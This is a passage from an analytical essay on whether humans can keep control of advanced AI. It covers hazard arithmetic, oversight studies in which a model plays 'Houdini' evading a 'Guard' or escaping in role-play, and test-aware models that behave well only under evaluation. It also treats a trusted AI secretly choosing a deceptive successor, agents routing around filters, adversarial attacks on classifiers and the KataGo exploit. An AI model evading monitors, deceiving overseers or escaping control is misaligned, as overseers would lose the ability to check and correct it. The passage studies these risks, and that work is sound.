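
Perpetual motion machines are impossible because they would have to create energy from nothing or turn heat entirely into work, which the laws of thermodynamics forbid. Nobody has found a similar law about safety. Motion can also last a very long time without breaking any law, as the Moon's has for more than four billion years. Friction is a better analogy, since a wheel that loses a little energy on every turn eventually stops, just as a system that runs the same small risk every year eventually fails. But this leaves open how long failure takes and whether the yearly risk has to stay the same.

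The comparison with flawless software sets too high a standard. A bug causes a catastrophe only if something triggers it, the effects are severe and no other safeguard stops them. Fridman similarly argued that getting a model to do something unintended is a long way from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage will grow with the systems' abilities, but that wouldn't show that every bug in a superintelligence would be fatal.

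He is right that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, though people may get many chances to learn from smaller failures beforehand. *Why They Disagree* compares his reasoning with that of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would let engineers add guardrails along the way. LeCun's example is the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, without a general theory of safety. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help defeat rogue ones. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

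Yampolskiy's claim about formal verification is true of any physical system, because a proof covers only a model of the physical world. He is also right that code stored elsewhere is a weakness. A system that can write to the internet could leave instructions there and follow them later, and an inspection of its own code would miss them. Engineers could restrict where the system writes, but that would make it less useful.

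Whether AI keeps improving as forecast depends partly on what people choose to do. Yampolskiy, who says that the only way to win this game is not to play it, wants people to stop improving it.

Together, the premises give good support to the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but they don't settle Fridman's question about the next hundred years. Yampolskiy said that people can keep up with AI "for a while" but not indefinitely. Fridman introduced him as someone who puts the chance that AGI kills everyone at 99.99% or more. A constant risk would have to be about 9% a year to reach 99.99% within a century, and at 1% a year it would take more than 900 years. The eight premises are consistent with either annual rate.

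### How yearly risks add up

The hazard in a given year is the probability of losing control during that year if people have kept it until then. If the hazard in year $t$ is $p_t$, the chance of still having control after $T$ years is

$$S(T) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

With a constant annual hazard $p$, the chance of keeping control for $T$ years is $(1-p)^T$. At 1% a year, that chance is about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. For any constant hazard above zero, it approaches zero as $T$ grows.

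The hazard can also fall as people learn. For small $p$, $1-p$ is close to $e^{-p}$, so the product is close to $e^{-(p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_T)}$. So if no single year brings certain failure, people have a positive chance of keeping control forever exactly when the yearly hazards have a finite sum. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year in the first decade, 0.5% in the second, and keeps halving every decade. The hazards then add up to 20%, and the chance of never losing control is about 82%.

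A hazard that falls towards zero can still be too high for control to last forever. If the hazard in year $t$ is $1/(100+t)$, it starts just below 1% and keeps shrinking, but the chance of still having control after $T$ years is $100/(100+T)$, which also shrinks towards zero.

| Yearly hazard | Control after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
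| One in 100,000, constant | 99.9% | 99% | 0 |
| $1/(100+t)$ in year $t$ | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Either none or 2% every year, equally likely | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The second row fails Yampolskiy's standard, but most people would be delighted with it.

The last row shows that a single figure for this year's risk can mislead. Someone who thinks a design is equally likely to be perfectly sound or to have a 2% hazard every year will put the first year's risk at 1%. But she will put the chance of keeping control for a thousand years at 50%, not the 0.004% that a constant 1% annual risk would give, because her main uncertainty is whether the design is sound, and that doesn't change from year to year. If control lasts a century, she can become about 88% confident that the design is sound. So a forecaster who expects a 1% risk this year has to explain where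 the risk comes from before anyone can extend the forecast to later years.

LeCun and Yampolskiy can be read as disagreeing about whether the hazard will fall or rise over time. It should fall if engineers fix each failure and the fixes last, but rise if the gap between AI's abilities and people's keeps widening, as Yampolskiy expects.

Some opponents of AGI go further and argue that the total hazard must grow without limit. They imagine machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Components that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them spread would become more common. Since electronic hardware can tolerate temperatures and pressures that would kill a person, the environment would gradually become unfit for humans. This argument doesn't require any machine to want to harm people.

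The argument identifies a pressure, but it would also have to show that nothing can counteract that pressure. Rust will eventually bring down any neglected steel bridge, but a maintenance crew can keep one standing for as long as the crew keeps working. The argument is stronger if the machines under this pressure are also the ones responsible for counteracting it, because then nobody independent is left to correct them. That is a reason to keep people able to intervene, but it doesn't show that they will fail to intervene.

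### The half-life of control

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the constant-hazard formula into a measure called the control half-life. They suppose that people have to oversee a more capable AI at regular intervals of length $\tau$, that each attempt fails with probability $p$, and that any failure causes a permanent loss of control. The time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

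$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

If $p$ is 10% and there is one attempt a year, the half-life is 6.6 years. With one attempt every five years, it is 33 years. With yearly attempts and $p$ reduced to 1%, it is 69 years. So people can extend control by making each attempt safer or by making risky attempts, such as developing much stronger systems, less often.

To learn how $p$ might depend on ability, Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of games. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

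They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game and used them to study nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Their estimates below are for a final system rated 400 points above the first Guard, with the best number of steps.

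| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

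These results are poor and get worse as the gap widens. The 51.7% for Debate is little better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. With a 90% failure rate, the half-life formula implies that people would probably lose control at the first attempt.

But the games differ greatly from real oversight. The Houdinis were told to play a part, and in Wargames another language model invented the events and decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often mainly because their flaws worked more often, and they were no better at hiding the flaws that worked. The games also have no safeguard beyond the Guard, whereas people in a laboratory might still have time to notice and respond after a check fails. The results are evidence against relying on a single weaker overseer to control a much stronger system. But they don't measure $p$ for any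 real system, and Engels and colleagues call for more realistic tests before anyone uses their method to estimate it.

### Can total risk stay low through many rounds of self-improvement?

The requirement for a finite sum has an early counterpart in a passage by Yudkowsky that Yampolskiy quotes. Yudkowsky says an impossibility proof must show that even a low cumulative risk over many rounds of self-modification is unattainable. A system would achieve low cumulative risk if its total risk over all the rounds stayed below, say, 1%, even though no single round was certain to be safe.

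Theorems about undecidability don't exclude this, because they concern procedures that must be right about every program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) comes closer, because it considers a gate that accepts or rejects changes an AI proposes to itself. When the proposals can refer to the gate, no gate that always reaches a verdict can both reject every change that fails to improve the system and accept every change that does. Allowing the gate to make random choices with a bounded rate of error doesn't help, and neither does hiding it from the AI. But a gate that rejects some good changes can also reject all the bad ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out low cumulative risk. Limiting how long each evaluation runs and the number of proposals also removes the obstacle, though only for the limited score that the gate measures.

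*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) is the closest attempt to meet Yudkowsky's test. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that a gate accepts the $n$th proposed change if the change is unsafe, and $u_n$ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite, which leaves a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the sum of the $u_n$ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

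Scrivens considers gates that classify changes by features whose values overlap between safe and unsafe changes. For such a gate,

$$u_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore also accept fewer safe ones. If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^2$, for example, the sum of the $u_n$ is finite under Scrivens's assumptions, and improvement eventually stops.

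The effect is large even over a limited run. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the AI proposes a million changes. If the $\delta_n$ add up to 1, the best such gate accepts about 87 improvements. But a total of 1 is a lot of risk. If the total is 0.01, which is closer to what "low" should mean, then by the same formula the gate accepts about two.

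This still isn't the proof that Yudkowsky described. The theorem doesn't cover some slowly falling sequences of risk, for which a classifier could in principle meet both conditions. It also doesn't cover gates that accept only changes with a proof of safety. Scrivens tested one of these on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that Scrivens had correctly estimated how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes in its parameters. The theory also counts accepted changes without measuring how much each achieves, so 87 accepted changes might be plenty if they were big improvements, and a proof-based gate could approve half a million that hardly matter.

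Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, show how to keep the total risk of error low over an unlimited number of changes. Their method gives the $k$th test an error allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these allowances add up to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test may wrongly approve a change with probability 2.5%, the second with probability 0.83%, and so on. The chance of *ever* adopting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%.

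The later tests are stricter, but the amount of data they need is not prohibitive. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, detecting a two-point improvement 90% of the time takes about 59,000 observations in the first test, 158,000 in the thousandth and 249,000 in the millionth. This is compatible with Scrivens's theorem, which assumes a gate has a fixed amount of information about each change, because a tester can collect more.

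The guarantee is narrower than Yudkowsky's requirement because it holds only if the AI cannot alter the part of the system that runs the tests, and because those tests measure improvement on a fixed score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that the second limit matters, since accepted changes can raise a limited score in every round while the true score falls. So no proof yet rules out a low cumulative risk, but the construction that achieves one protects only what people can measure.

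### Holding on until something better arrives

Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires are at best temporary ways to control a superintelligence. A plan that relied on them forever would therefore fail. But people might use them for a decade or two, while research makes advanced AI less dangerous or until AI systems that people have good reason to trust can do much of the safety work. Yudkowsky thinks people would need a century and unlimited retries. Temporary control would give them part of that time, but not the retries.

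Suppose that handing important decisions to advanced AI today would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe. If people hold it under tight control for ten years at a hazard of 1% a year, and research meanwhile cuts the risk of the handover to 5%, their chance of success is

$$0.99^{10} \times 0.95 \approx 86\%,$$

compared with 70% if they don't wait. A hazard that would be disastrous over a thousand years costs them less than ten percentage points over ten. If the hazard is 5% a year, the chance drops to 57%, and they would do better to hand over at once, if those are the only choices. The two plans are equally good at about 3% a year.

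Waiting helps only if the handover becomes safer in the meantime. If the risk of the handover is still 30% after ten years, the chance of success falls to 63%, because people have also run the risk of losing control during those years. They could refuse to hand over and restrict or shut down the systems instead, so a plan of this kind should settle in advance how much progress is enough for a handover.

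The main objection is that relying on trusted AI only passes the problem on, because the trusted AI will have to control a successor that may be far more capable. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that if people have a control problem when they switch on a more powerful AI, then an AI has one too when it does the same.

By Gans's argument, an AI also has a reason to be careful, since it may not want to build a successor it can't control. The first trusted system may also be better placed than people were, because it can work faster, run many copies of itself and check more of the successor's work. Each handover might therefore be safer than the last. With twenty handovers at a 2% risk each, the chance that all of them succeed is 67%. If the risk starts at 2% and halves with each handover, the chance is about 96%, even with unlimited handovers.

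Whether the risk would fall depends on whether overseers or the systems they oversee gain more from each increase in ability. In a simplified model, Engels and colleagues found cases where dividing a large gap in ability into many small steps raises the chance of successful oversight from about 5% to about 95%. When the overseen system has the advantage even against an overseer of equal general ability, extra steps lower that chance, and a single step appears to work best. The low success rates in their four games are already based on the best number of steps.

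Errors may also carry over from one handover to the next. If the first trusted AI is secretly working against people, it can choose a successor that does the same and report that all is well. A 5% chance of this would limit the overall chance of success to about 95%, however reliable the later checks were, unless people kept an independent way of detecting it.

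## How low a failure rate tests and engineering can establish

A constant hazard of one in 100,000 a year would give people a 99% chance of staying in control for a thousand years. But before anyone relies on a system for that reason, someone has to find out that its hazard is that low. A developer who tried to do this just by running the system and waiting would need about 300,000 years without a failure. At very low failure rates, showing that control is sufficient can be harder than achieving it.

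### The rule of three

Suppose a system has passed $n$ trials without failing, and that it has the same chance $p$ of failing each time. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ would make the record very surprising, so we can reject any value that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The highest value we can't reject is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

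because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most 1%. To claim one in a million she needs three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if the system fails once along the way.

The same arithmetic applies to running time. To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, a tester has to run it for three billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once shortens that to about 340 years.

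A company whose chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day would reach three billion trials in a month. But its customers would bear the risk during that month, and someone would have to be able to tell which conversations had led to harm. If the harm is an epidemic that a user starts two years later, a month with no recorded harm is very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of trials, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows. Retraining a model produces a new system, and the old version's clean record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that developers can show the retraining did no damage.

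### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli consider a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this target runs for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until its first failure would therefore take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid such long tests.

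Programmers normally find a fault, fix it and test again. A statistical model can project how reliable the program will become as the fixes accumulate. Butler and Finelli applied this kind of model to data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, that program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

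Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command-and-control system on which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

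Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean run of $t_0$ hours. She should put the chance that the system lasts another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

Someone who starts with good reasons for confidence can claim more, but the reasons available are usually weak. If a company's methods produced highly reliable software in all 20 of its previous projects, the chance that they will do so again is 21 in 22 by a standard formula. That leaves about a 5% chance that they won't, which is far higher than one in a billion.

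Engineers may already have built a program that fails less than once in a billion hours, but they wouldn't know until it had run for a very long time.

Testing is more promising for systems that are rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their target would be expected to take about 16 months. They warned that programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. This approach can't speed up tests of a flight-control program, which already handles ten or more inputs a second.

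### What aviation and nuclear power do instead

The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on aircraft system design, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), nonetheless calls for catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the corresponding limit as one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from dividing up a limit for the whole aircraft. All of its systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. About 100 different failures could each cause an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. This target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

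Engineers establish an aircraft's low failure rate by measuring how often individual parts break, rather than by flying for three billion hours. They arrange the parts so that several must break at once before the aircraft is in danger. Under the FAA circular, designers assume that single failures will happen and make sure that the crew can still land.

This method doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out and every copy of a program has the same design faults from the start. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion figure excluded software faults, and that the guidance for avionics software set no error rate because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. Certifiers relied on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this keeps the very low rate as a requirement while accepting weaker evidence that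 the software meets it.

British nuclear regulators reduced the reliability they asked of software. Under draft guidance from 1991, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure by running 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, software with that failure rate would leave a one-in-10,000 chance each year that the shutdown failed. A plant that needs a lower risk therefore also needs a separate safety mechanism.

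Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also sets limits for a nuclear plant as a whole. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

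| Target | What it limits | Clean record needed to show it by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion per flight hour | Each type of catastrophic failure on an airliner | 3 billion flight hours |
| One in a million per plant-year | Death of a member of the public, "broadly acceptable" level | 3 million plant-years |
| One in 10,000 per plant-year | Death of a member of the public, highest tolerable level | 30,000 plant-years |
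| One in 10,000 per demand | Failure of safety-critical software in a nuclear plant | 30,000 demands |

### Arguing for a rate that nobody can measure

When engineers can't measure a system's overall failure rate, they have to argue that it is low enough. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can check it. It breaks a claim about a particular system in a particular setting into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states what remains in doubt. Many older standards prescribe which tests a developer must run, whereas a safety case lets developers choose their own methods but requires them to show that the system meets its goals.

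Suppose a company wants an AI agent to work with its customer records for six months. The claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of sending any record outside the company. The argument is that every outgoing message passes through a filter, so a leak can happen only if the agent tries to send a record and the filter misses it. As evidence, testers sent 30,000 forbidden messages and the filter stopped them all, so by the rule of three it misses at most one in 10,000. An earlier trial suggests that the agent will try to send a record about five times in six months. Five attempts, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through, give a one-in-2,000 chance of a leak, so the claim seems to hold.

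The argument could still be wrong. The test messages may not resemble the agent's, the agent may find a route that avoids the filter, or an administrator may change the settings in the fourth month. If reviewers think there is a 2% chance that a problem like these will cause a leak, they can't accept the claim, and a million more test messages wouldn't help. They could ask for a second barrier or remove the agent's access to the most sensitive records.

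AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for their models. A developer who writes one usually wants approval, so independent reviewers have to look for what the argument leaves out.

### Safeguards that fail together

Most systems that could cause a disaster have several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

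Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a power cut that disables all three. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own 0.9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

$$0.001 + 0.009^3 \approx 0.001,$$

or about once in a thousand. The system is a thousand times less safe than the calculation for independent layers suggests.

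| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | Independent failures | 1% of failures share a cause | 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| Three | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures are shared across layers, adding a third or fourth layer barely improves safety, but removing nine-tenths of the shared failures makes the system ten times as safe.

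Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many, even if the two teams never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear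 evidence that separate versions give some gain over a single version.

Testers can easily miss a correlation between failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails about once in 10,000 hours, and at least two fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions failed independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

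### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai applied this reasoning to alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them.

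The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a variant, an AI rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Dung and Mai think all three could fail if the model became far more capable than its supervisors or learned early in training to deceive them. All three could also fail if judging an answer were nearly as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. Combining them would therefore give less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses.

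They see more promise in a pair of techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system unless the debaters colluded. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten that method, but a model that had learned to deceive early might fool it. Like all but one of the seven techniques, both depend on training that carries over to new situations.

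These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques judged to share a weakness can still fail at different times. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and legal controls, which may have quite different weaknesses from any training method.

Arithmetic supports the advice to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses. Suppose a developer's existing technique fails 1% of the time. If she adds another that also fails 1% of the time, but half of its failures coincide with the first technique's, both will fail about 0.5% of the time. If she instead adds a much worse technique that fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first, both will fail only 0.1% of the time.

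Separate organisations can also fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that a local fault could become widespread if essential institutions depend on the same AI models and infrastructure.

### Thresholds for AI risk

Developers also need a failure rate to aim for. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm, as in aviation. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. In 2024 they wrote that some companies had published capability thresholds, but none seemed to have set a clear risk threshold.

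Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. For example, suppose society will tolerate an extra one-in-10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone start an epidemic, and that 20 people a year would try. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than one in 200,000. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which the model would raise it by that much.

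But nobody can measure an increase of one in 200,000, and nobody knows how many people would try. So Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and to use risk thresholds to inform their decisions but not determine them.

If a limit is set in advance, a company can't look at its risk estimate afterwards and decide that this much risk is fine. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. They also think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

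Regulators have usually copied limits on accident probability from other industries, but none of these limits covers an accident that kills everyone. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Probabilities for something that has never happened

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of AI extinction probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, by calculating it from a reliable theory, or by asking people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts were good. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands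 of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. For extinction by AI, there are no similar events and no such theory.

A good record doesn't help either, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always right and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Rare events therefore provide too little evidence for judging forecasters, much as they do for testing software. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%.

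A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends such numbers in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that people who state their beliefs as probabilities can be held to account. That is a good reason to publish forecasts about AI progress over the next few years, which can soon be checked, but a weaker reason to publish forecasts of extinction, which nobody will be able to check.

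Aryeh Englander replied in a reader comment on the AI Snake Oil essay that if forecasters can't justify a figure of 3%, they can't justify one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore helps developers if a government needs a high probability to justify restricting AI, but hurts them if they need a low probability to justify releasing a system.

One way forward is to count events that happen more often than catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. For instance, engineers could count how often AI agents try to get around their restrictions and how often a safeguard stops them. Astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger, but nobody has found a similar law connecting small AI failures to catastrophic ones.

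### When sufficient is almost as hard to show as perfect

A developer can show a failure rate below one in 1,000 by running 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, so she doesn't need a proof and the theorems against perfect guarantees are irrelevant to her. At one in a billion, her task is much closer to guaranteeing perfection, because no practical test can distinguish a system that fails once in a billion hours from one that fails once in ten million, or from one that never fails. She has to reason about how the system works and cover every way it could fail, as she would to prove perfect safety. The chance of a mistake in that reasoning then limits what she can claim, just as doubt about the world model limits a proof.

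These obstacles give Yampolskiy's conclusion some practical support that his theorems don't. If someone will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, no existing method could show that a superintelligence meets that limit. She would have the same reason to withhold approval as someone who demands certainty.

But she still has options that would make no sense if she required certainty. Like the nuclear regulators, she can rely on each safeguard only as far as tests support, add separate ones, and look for causes that could defeat them all. She can also give the system only jobs in which a failure would be recoverable, so that a failure rate of one in 1,000, which she can measure, is low enough.

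## Why an adversary that searches for failures changes the standard

A measured failure rate of one in 1,000 depends on the inputs the testers used as well as on the system. If someone chooses inputs to make the system fail, the rate can climb towards 100% even though the system hasn't changed. Pérez-Acle's checkers, which did well on random programs but failed on programs written against them, are a small example.

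### One flaw among a million inputs

Imagine a system that accepts a million different inputs and fails on exactly one of them. Someone who makes a million random tries will meet the flaw at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

Someone who can work out where the flaw is needs only one try.

Most searchers fall in between. If the inputs are numbered and each failed try reveals whether the flaw has a higher or lower number, 20 tries are always enough, because each try can rule out half of the remaining inputs. So the same flaw can take about a million tries, or 20, or one, depending on how much the searcher learns along the way. The rule of three applies only to a searcher who learns nothing.

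There is a limit to the damage a searcher can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate in ordinary use, and let $r$ be the largest factor by which the searcher makes any input more common than it would normally be. Then

$$P(\text{failure with the searcher}) \le r\,\varepsilon.$$

If the searcher submits the flawed input every time, that input becomes a million times as common, so the bound is 100%. A searcher with less freedom is less dangerous. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 answers in its ordinary way and then picks one. No answer becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it would be in a single ordinary draft. If one ordinary answer in a million is harmful, the chance that the system gives a harmful one is at most one in 1,000, even if it picks a harmful answer whenever one appears among the drafts. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting AI systems in roughly this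 way in 2016.

### Ten thousand small nudges

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small picture, and every weight is +1 or −1. Suppose also that every input changes by 0.01, up or down.

If the directions are random, about half of the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel and the total typically moves by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. If someone chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, every change raises the total, which rises by $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. The chosen changes are no larger than the random ones, but they move the total 100 times as far. With $d$ inputs the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$, so the gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

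Suppose the total for some picture is 20. The chance that random changes of this size would turn the yes into a no is less than one in $10^{86}$, so nobody would see it happen in random testing. But someone who chose the direction of each change could turn the yes into a no by changing each input by slightly more than 0.002.

In a test on a classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as a chosen disturbance to do harm. The factor is less than $\sqrt{2{,}500} = 50$ because the paper counted random noise as harmful once it changed 1% of the answers.

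Attackers don't need full control of the inputs either. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can change the inputs only along a randomly chosen 1% of the available directions. With 10,000 inputs, that attacker needs a disturbance about ten times as large as the smallest one that works, while random noise has to be about 100 times as large as that smallest disturbance. Neural networks aren't linear, but researchers have since found many altered pictures that fool them.

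### A champion that loses to a weak player

The same gap appears in a much more capable system, the Go program KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but couldn't see the network's parameters.

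KataGo considers many possible continuations, counted as "visits", before each move. With 4,096 visits it plays much better than any human, but the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Even when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. During most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the decisive loss. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

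Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. Three years of heavy use by experts was good evidence that KataGo rarely blundered in ordinary games, but no evidence about how it would play against an opponent who was looking for blunders.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from the dangerous kind of position. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

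*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed up by testing three defences. The first was more of this special practice, and later versions of KataGo had had at least twice as much. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

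| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 | 14% |
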